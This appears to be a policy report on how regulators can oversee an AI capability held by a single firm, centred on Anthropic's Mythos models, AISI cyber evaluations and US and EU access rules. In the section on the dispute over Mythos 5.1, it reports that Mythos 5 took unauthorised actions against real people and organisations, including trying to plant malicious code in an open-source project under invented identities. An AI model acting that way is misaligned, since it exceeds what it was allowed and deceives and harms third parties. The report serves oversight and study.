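# Regulating a safety-critical AI capability that only one firm possesses

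## What a regulator loses when there is only one firm

Safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether, and on what conditions, a company may sell or operate something that could hurt people. They license medicines, aircraft and medical devices, and some now issue permits for driverless cars. A few governments have also set up institutes to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Regulators developed most of their methods in industries with several firms, but they sometimes have to act when only one company has a capability or is allowed to deploy it. That company, the sole developer, usually also holds most of the test data and employs most of the people who understand the product, so the regulator has to judge the company mostly on material the company provides.

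A second firm normally gives a regulator four things that the first cannot. One is a comparison, because if one firm's product fails twice as often as the other's, somebody has to explain why. Another is rival experts, who understand the technology and have a commercial reason to contradict the first firm's claims. The regulator can also repeat a test on the second firm's product, which helps to show whether a fault belongs to one design or to the whole technology. Finally, the second firm is an alternative supplier, so the regulator can withdraw the first firm's permission without taking the product away from everyone who relies on it.

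Economists have studied these benefits for decades, mostly with prices in mind. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* starts from the premise that competitors probably know something about the incumbent's secrets, and that a regulator can try to extract what they know. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, stress that a regulator who can turn to another supplier can stop dealing with a firm that claims to have high costs, which leaves the firm less room to exaggerate.

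The water industry in England and Wales shows the value of a regulator being able to compare firms, even when customers cannot choose between them. Each water company is a regional monopoly, so a household loses no choice of supplier when two of them merge. Parliament has nonetheless kept a special merger regime for these companies since privatisation in 1989. The Competition and Markets Authority explains in *Water and sewerage mergers* (2015) that the regime is meant to protect the ability of Ofwat, the water regulator, to compare companies when it sets prices and quality targets. A merger that is likely to damage those comparisons can go to an in-depth investigation for that reason alone, unless the benefits to customers outweigh the damage.

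### Information asymmetry

A second firm is useful because the first knows things about its product's safety that the regulator does not know and cannot easily find out. This is called information asymmetry. Armstrong and Sappington attribute the firm's advantage to its greater resources, its daily management of production and its direct contact with customers. They distinguish hidden information (facts about the firm's situation) from hidden action (how hard its managers try). In safety work, the hidden information might be a fault found in an internal test, and the hidden action might be how hard the engineers looked for faults.

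A standard model that Armstrong and Sappington set out puts a price on this ignorance. Suppose a monopolist's cost per unit is either 8 or 12, with even odds, and only the firm knows which. A firm with a cost of 8 will be tempted to claim 12 and keep the difference. The regulator's best policy is to let a firm that reports 12 charge this price:

p = H + [q / (1 − q)] × (1 − a) × (H − L)

H and L are the two possible costs, q is the probability of the low one, and a is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the regulator puts on a dollar of profit relative to a dollar of benefit to customers. When q is one half and a is zero, the regulator sets a price of 16 for a firm that reports the high cost, and taxes away what an honest firm would earn at that price. A low-cost firm that lied could still keep 4 on each unit, but it would sell fewer units at 16 than at 12, so lying is less profitable. The customers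 of an honest high-cost firm pay 4 more than the 12 the product costs to make, only because the regulator cannot tell who is honest.

### Yardstick competition

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a way round the problem: the price that a regulated firm receives should depend on the costs of identical firms. In the simplest version, the regulator holds each firm to the average of the others:

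price for a firm = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (n − 1), where n is the number of firms

If three firms have costs of 8, 10 and 12, the regulator sets the first firm's price at 11, the second's at 10 and the third's at 9, each the average of the other two firms' costs. Because a firm's own cost doesn't affect its price, it keeps whatever it saves. The regulator needs to know the costs in the firms' accounts but doesn't need to understand the technology. Shleifer pointed to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, which paid hospitals in a very similar way, with cases grouped by diagnosis.

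Under yardstick competition, a regulator compares each firm's costs with the average costs of the other firms. With only one firm, there are no other costs to average, so the regulator has no yardstick.

The firm's own past performance can partly substitute for comparison with other firms. Armstrong and Sappington note that observing one monopolist repeatedly can replace observing several, provided that conditions stay the same and the firm does not look ahead. Neither assumption suits a fast-moving technology. If a developer rewrites its software every few months, the regulator is comparing different systems, and if the developer expects good results to bring tougher targets, it has a reason to hold back some improvement.

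Yardstick regulation has weaknesses even when there are many firms. The firms may collude, or work in conditions too different to compare. The rule also penalizes a firm whose research helps its rivals, because it lowers the price that firm may charge when their costs fall.

The idea can also apply to safety if the regulator replaces cost with a failure rate, such as crashes per million miles, faults per thousand devices, or the share of dangerous requests that an AI model fulfils on a common test. But it works less neatly than it does for cost. Serious failures are rare, and the firm may be the only one recording them, whereas costs appear in its accounts. A firm that beats the average on cost profits automatically, but the regulator has to add its own reward or penalty for safety. Comparing firms also shows only what others have achieved, and a product can match the average and still be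 unsafe if the others are unsafe too.

The water regulator's experience suggests that having one fewer company to compare weakens comparisons of quality, though perhaps less than comparisons of cost. In its opinion on Pennon's acquisition of Bristol Water, Ofwat found that the merger most harmed its comparisons of basic costs and did less harm to its comparisons of quality. But Ofwat still had other companies to compare. CCW, the consumer body for water customers, supports remedies such as making merged companies report their performance separately, which works because there are still two operations to report on.

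A second firm can also help just by reporting its costs. Suppose two firms work in similar conditions. When firm A's costs are truly high, firm B's are low a quarter of the time, and when A's are low, B's are low three-quarters of the time. The regulator wants to cover A's fixed cost of 100. If A claims high costs, the regulator pays it 200 when B also reports high costs and fines it 200 when B reports low ones. On average, A then receives 100 if it is honest and loses 100 if it lies, so it gains from lying only if the lie brings in more than 200 elsewhere. Regulators can rarely impose fines of any size they like, and the scheme assumes that B tells the truth.

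Armstrong and Sappington point out that an audit of A would serve exactly the same purpose as B's report. A regulator with only one firm can therefore use an audit instead, which in safety regulation means an outside evaluation. The audit works only if the odds of a bad result differ between a firm that is telling the truth and one that is not. If the firm can arrange a good result either way, no schedule of payments and fines will help.

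### Regulatory capture

Dependence on one firm also raises the fear of regulatory capture. The term commonly means that a regulator comes to serve the firm it regulates, through dependence, shared staff or a shared outlook. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term only when the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to show that policy shifted in this way and that the industry plausibly caused the shift.

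Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture much too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the Interstate Commerce Commission, as it aged, would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it proves only that Olney expected it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits but leaves some.

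The looser meaning of capture is probably more useful when there is only one developer, because it doesn't require intent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how capture can arise from routine contact in technical fields where officials find it hard not to defer to the firms' experts. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) gives a formal model in which the firm holds the knowledge and the agency can learn only by watching the firm regulate itself. In the model, the more complex the subject, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wants. The model also implies a problem for strict regulators, because the firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, for fear that the agency will exploit the results.

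It is uncertain how often companies overwhelm officials with technical material in AI policy, but one recent study is mildly reassuring. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, business comments contained less evidence than the rest, while universities, governments and civil-society groups supplied more research and legal sources. If companies were using public comments to overwhelm officials, their comments should have contained the most evidence. But the study covers only sources cited in public, and a sole developer's advantage lies largely in internal results that outsiders cannot cite.

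### Three fields and their regulators

Regulators have faced this problem in at least three fields, including driverless cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may run them as a commercial passenger service. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and investigates defects.

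The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and has a separate route to market, De Novo classification, for low- and moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for their governments. Both grew out of institutes that relied on voluntary cooperation from developers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raised the concern that this reliance might weaken support for effective regulation, but acknowledged that gathering expertise in one agency could make later rules technically sounder.

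### Four kinds of sole possession

How much a regulator loses depends on why only one firm has the capability. It loses least when the firm has a temporary technical lead. OpenAI had one in September 2024, when it previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a comparable model that anyone could download. In such a case, a regulator that can wait will be able to compare firms again within months, but any standard it writes before then can draw on only one design.

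A patent or a regulatory exclusivity keeps rival sellers out for years, but it leaves the rival experts in place. Congress, for instance, gave the maker of a drug for a rare disease seven years during which the FDA generally will not approve the same drug from anyone else for that disease. Chemists at other companies can still read the patents and published trials and dispute the maker's claims, but the regulator has no other supplier to send patients to.

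A firm can also be the only one with a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes Waymo as the only driverless-car company with a deployment permit, although elsewhere it gives the number as one or two. Thirty-six companies had permits to test with a driver on board. The DMV can therefore ask many firms about the technology, but it can compare Waymo's record in full public service with those of very few others.

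Finally, a company may withhold a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The regulator then loses outside scrutiny as well as a rival firm for comparison. Customers, journalists and academics find many of a product's faults by using it, which they cannot do without access to the model. The regulator also cannot be sure that only one firm has the capability, since another may have it without disclosing it.

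### What independence means here

An evaluation is independent to the extent that the firm cannot determine its result. Five things affect its independence, and a firm can give up control of one while keeping control of the other four.

Most obviously, the firm controls which version of the system the evaluator sees, for how long, and how much of its inner workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do it through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

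The firm also controls its own test results and incident logs, so an evaluator who can use the product freely may still not know what they contain. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

A company that can choose its own evaluator may shop around for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent this. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. This dependence is harder to avoid with one developer than with a dozen, because an evaluator who specialises in the only product has no other possible client except the government.

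The last thing a regulator loses is publication. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full report may contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse. They propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to the regulator.

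## Establishing what the firm has and whether it is alone

Before a regulator can demand a test or write a standard, it has to know what the firm's product can do and whether any other firm's product can do the same. The California DMV can look up which firms hold permits for driverless cars, but when a developer withholds an AI model from release, that developer may be the only source of information about it.

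A developer can gain by overstating or understating what its model can do. A reputation for dangerous ability attracts publicity, customers and investors, while seeming less capable leads to fewer rules. A firm can also understate a capability without saying anything false. AI models usually do better when they can work on a task for longer, so the firm could publish only the results its model achieved in a short time.

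The regulator also needs to know whether any other firm has the capability, because a rule written around one firm quickly becomes outdated. If the rule names the firm or describes its product, a second firm that catches up will either escape the rule or have to meet a standard designed for another firm's product. A regulator that wrongly believes only one firm has the capability will also miss the chance to compare firms.

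### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic claimed that the model could both find flaws and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Much of the later disagreement arose because people did not distinguish between these two skills.

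Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations, called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. The announcement names twelve members, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) accepted that Anthropic appeared to be acting responsibly, but objected that a private company alone was deciding which critical infrastructure to defend first. Most of the people who could check Anthropic's claims were also its partners and were using credits it had given them.

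### What AISI found

AISI was an exception. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which it published that April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

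That next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also Anthropic's, so the six-step gap is Anthropic's lead over its own earlier product. Its lead over other companies was at least as large.

This is better evidence than Anthropic's own examples because AISI built the network and chose the test. The test was not entirely secret, since AISI had described the network in a paper. It was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

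A regulator that had used only shorter tests might have concluded that Anthropic had no lead. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that Anthropic's model was broadly level with its rivals on AISI's isolated tasks. Some of those tasks had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest single tasks every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was completing five of them every time.

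The results also depended on which version of the model was tested. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a version saved later in development. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. In June, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), identified this stronger version as the one that Glasswing members had received on 7 April. If so, AISI's first published results understated the capability those companies already had.

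### What the smaller models were given

The best-known evidence for scepticism comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested eight small or cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments), detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery.

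But Fort had already done much of the searching for the models. Each model received only the faulty function, an explanation of where its input came from, and a request to look for security flaws. For the subtler OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also hinted at the kind of error involved, and only one model in eight fully worked out the problem. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on what the models would manage in a search with no hints.

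Fort later showed the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Six models examined it three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. A model that called every passage faulty would have scored perfectly on the original test. A forum commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* contrasted searching a large body of code for a flaw with judging whether a single passage contains one.

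Fort's second experiment, in *System Over Model*, is stronger. A simple program sent whole files to cheap models, which looked for flaws and then rechecked their own findings. Each of six models found the FreeBSD flaw in at least one of three runs when given the full file of about 1,650 lines. They raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file. Fort then scanned the core of FreeBSD, roughly 35,000 files, with one of the cheapest models. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the automatic checks. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and found real, previously unreported bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed.

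So cheap models can find some real flaws without a person marking the passage, if someone builds the right program around them and sorts the results. The program seems to matter a great deal. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, describes an experiment in which the security company Semgrep gave several other models ordinary coding tools and the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. None of the models found either flaw. The two companies' results are compatible, because Fort had written the prompts for this class of error and Semgrep's were general.

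None of AISLE's tests required a model to produce a working exploit, and Fort acknowledges that producing one may require a frontier model. Schneier's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, published on 13 April, similarly distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into an attack. It calls the launch "very much a PR play" but also says that the new models write effective exploits without human help. In a later essay, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier suggested that Anthropic could not afford a general release and could raise its valuation by hinting at capabilities it had not proved.

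The sceptics may have interests too. AISLE competes with Anthropic for this work, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports, citing LinkedIn, that Schneier apparently advises AISLE. A regulator should check such ties before treating two critics as independent of each other.

Reports from companies that used Mythos Preview don't settle how good it was at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the 423 security flaws it fixed in the Firefox browser that April. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched heavily, the model found one minor flaw. Epoch AI seems right to judge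 that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may have been mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

### How long Anthropic was alone

Anthropic was probably never the only firm whose AI could find software flaws. AISLE had been reporting previously unknown flaws in major software since 2025, using models from several companies.

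Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated network attack "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then matched that score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, dates both models' advances to April, so by this measure another firm caught up within weeks.

The newer Mythos checkpoint then scored 6 out of 10, but ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos had regained the lead. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and completed nine in total, the split would be six to three or wider by chance about 37% of the time.

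Anthropic was alone for longest in writing exploits. The benchmark ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. It leaves the browser's standard protections on and scores how far a model gets towards running arbitrary code. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview achieved this on 21 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on 2. The gap is much narrower on a broader benchmark, *ExploitGym*, where Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. Anthropic collaborated with the researchers behind both benchmarks, so a regulator should give them less weight than a test the firm had no part in.

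OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to MindFort's *How good is GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity?*. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* relays OpenAI's comparison table, in which the strongest version of GPT-5.6 scored 73.5% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 74.2%. On this measure, OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos Preview 80 days after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had meanwhile released Mythos 5, which scored 78%, so it was still slightly ahead, but it was no longer the only firm with the capability it had announced in April.

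Those 80 days run from one public announcement to another. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.6 for some time before announcing it. OpenAI also withheld GPT-5.4-Cyber from general release in April, so Anthropic may not have been alone even then.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, took longer to catch up. AISI found in July that the best of them performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI, testing a wider range of abilities, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The two institutes then tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that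 the model still completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits on a set of 41 tasks, while the leading US models produced 20.

### A test for sole possession

A regulator facing a similar announcement could begin with tests that no developer has seen. They should be hard enough that the best model falls well short of a perfect score, and include sound code as well as faulty code so that false alarms count against a model. The regulator should record which version it tested and get the firm to confirm in writing that customers have the same one. It should also run each test at several budgets. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, as they were in AISI's April tests, the regulator has established only a lower bound on the model's capability.

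The regulator should next run the same tests on rival and open models, with the same tools and amount of help. Ten attempts per model will reveal only very large differences. A regulator needs about 42 attempts per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60% and 30%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. AISI puts the cost of one full run on its network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 42 runs would cost about $3,600. At Mythos Preview's list price, which was five times higher, they would cost about $18,000. The regulator should also ask rival developers, in confidence, what their unreleased models can do.

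It should then write down exactly which capability is unique, which firm has it, and the test and date that the claim is based on. For Mythos Preview in May 2026, the statement might have read, "Of the models tested, only this one can turn about half of a set of 41 known browser flaws into full exploits with standard protections on." By then, it would have been false to say that only Anthropic had a model capable of attacking computer networks.

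Finally, the statement needs an expiry date. OpenAI caught up quickly, so three months seems a sensible maximum for a capability like this one, with an earlier review whenever a rival releases a stronger model. If the review finds that a second firm has the capability, the regulator should extend the rule to every firm that has it and start comparing them.

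## Obtaining the right to test

Once a regulator knows what a firm has, it needs to get hold of the product and test it. Whether it can insist on this depends mostly on the law governing the product's sale. If the firm needs approval before selling, it has to bring the regulator evidence. Otherwise, the regulator has to ask, and the firm can refuse or release the product without answering.

US law treats a new kind of medical device as high-risk by default, and the maker cannot sell it until the FDA approves it or puts it in a lower risk class. A maker that applies for De Novo classification has to supply the data that justifies the lower class. The FDA can ask for more data, and the maker earns nothing from the device while it waits. Similarly, a company cannot run driverless cars on California's public roads without a DMV permit, and it has to support its application with evidence. Neither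 agency's legal power depends on the number of firms, so the FDA can refuse the only maker of a device, although patients may then have no alternative.

The US and the UK have no comparable law for AI models, so outsiders can test a model before its release (pre-deployment testing) only if the developer agrees. A medical device maker loses sales when its application stalls, but an AI developer can release its model even if talks about testing stall, and the tester then loses the chance to find problems before release.

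### Europe in April

Approval laws also have a gap, because they usually apply only when a firm wants to sell or deploy something. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it off the market, and most European agencies had no way to examine it. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI said it had opened talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, was in contact with Anthropic under a voluntary code of practice. The office did not answer when asked whether it had access to Mythos.

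Laura Caroli, who had worked on the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because the model was not on the market. If Anthropic had released it there, the company would have had binding duties under EU law. However, the Commission's guidelines count internal use as a release if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A Commission spokesperson said that officials were examining the legal implications. Anthropic had withheld the model for safety reasons, but this may also have kept it outside the law that would have let regulators ask about its safety.

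AISI had no legal power over Anthropic either, yet it tested the model. The Decoder attributes this mainly to AISI's technical ability. The institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, had hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had already tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to fill senior posts, partly because of rigid pay rules. AISI's expertise probably explains why Anthropic was willing to work with it in April, but that expertise did not oblige Anthropic to continue.

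### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic later released another restricted model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 9 September 2026).

Both sides confirmed the basic facts. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the newspaper's report of concern inside the British government, which was based on unnamed sources.

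It was less clear why Anthropic had held the model back. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations, but AISI had been able to test it. In those tests, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In one case it tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations. That pause might explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but another explanation emerged two weeks later.

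According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to one of the two outlets, and the White House did not reply to either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that both companies had launched new models on 22 September. AISI had therefore apparently missed its chance to test those models before release.

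An unnamed senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The official also gave as reasons that the companies were American and that the US already had this policy for every new frontier model. The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws can find them in everyone's software, and a government may want to fix its own before more people can use the model. But Britain runs much of the same software. AISI's work is also most useful while the developer can still change a model's safeguards, so a review after launch is a poor substitute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

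The Trump administration soon reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The UK government announced the next day that AISI would continue to test models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But Narayan also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

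Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days before access returned, measured from the Politico report to the Telegraph report. Jones had reported the omission more than a month before the reversal, so AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer than that. A month is a long time in a field where OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview's browser exploits within 80 days. The October reversal restored AISI's access but gave it no new rights. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that AISI cannot compel any company to share a model, and that only legislation would change this.

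### Washington's voluntary framework

The American government's access also began with the developers' consent. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the testing public and did not cover every frontier developer. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to pre-release reviews, and in June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to join, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026).

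On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under this timetable, the government would see a model before even a limited release such as Project Glasswing.

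Thirty days was a compromise. A rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would miss risks if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short.

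The order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. But ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable is the version that Anthropic sells to the public, with more of its abilities blocked. The controls removed both from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the controls were apparently prompted by a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

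The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sets out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. These views are compatible because a developer has no legal duty to submit a model, but knows that the government may later use export controls to take it off the market. The threat gets officials access without any public rule on what they should test or what result would justify a restriction.

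### A rulebook that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and briefed a group of companies on it at the White House on 4 August. They told the companies they would not publish it. The public therefore knows the framework mainly from press reports, collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

According to these reports, the framework covers closed models (those not available for download) that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review it. The government will keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The developer's own employees would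 reportedly have limited access during the review, which matters because companies often use new models internally before anyone else sees them.

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. The government gave its fullest explanation in response to a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies were taking part and what legal authority it rested on. The government replied on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter, in which officials cited national security,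 a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential business information and the privacy of internal deliberation and legal advice. The framework is seven pages long. Most of the other records were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access, and the government said it had drawn those names from confidential customer lists.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. If it published the exact threshold, a developer could stop just short of it. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help anyone trying to steal the tool. But these reasons don't apply to basic procedure, such as who decides, how long a review takes, and how a developer can challenge the outcome. The June order called for classified tests but not a classified framework,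 yet the government said it could not release any part of the seven pages.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from left and right, including the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy would damage public trust and entrench the strongest companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, had earlier warned that any administration could use a regulatory choke point as a political tool, and preferred voluntary testing by CAISI. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worried that a president could approve a favoured company's model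 and hold back a rival's without anyone outside knowing.

Smaller firms complained that companies officials had not briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. This could help developers who are trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

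It is hard to judge how much the framework favours the leading firms without reading it.

The secrecy also affects foreign regulators. On 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

### Powers to compel access

The European Union has the clearest power to demand access. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. The Commission can also evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if this material doesn't show whether the developer is complying or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means,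 including access to source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, so the Commission could not have used them in April even if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in Europe. The powers also do not require a developer to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model, and a model kept off the EU market may still fall outside the Act.

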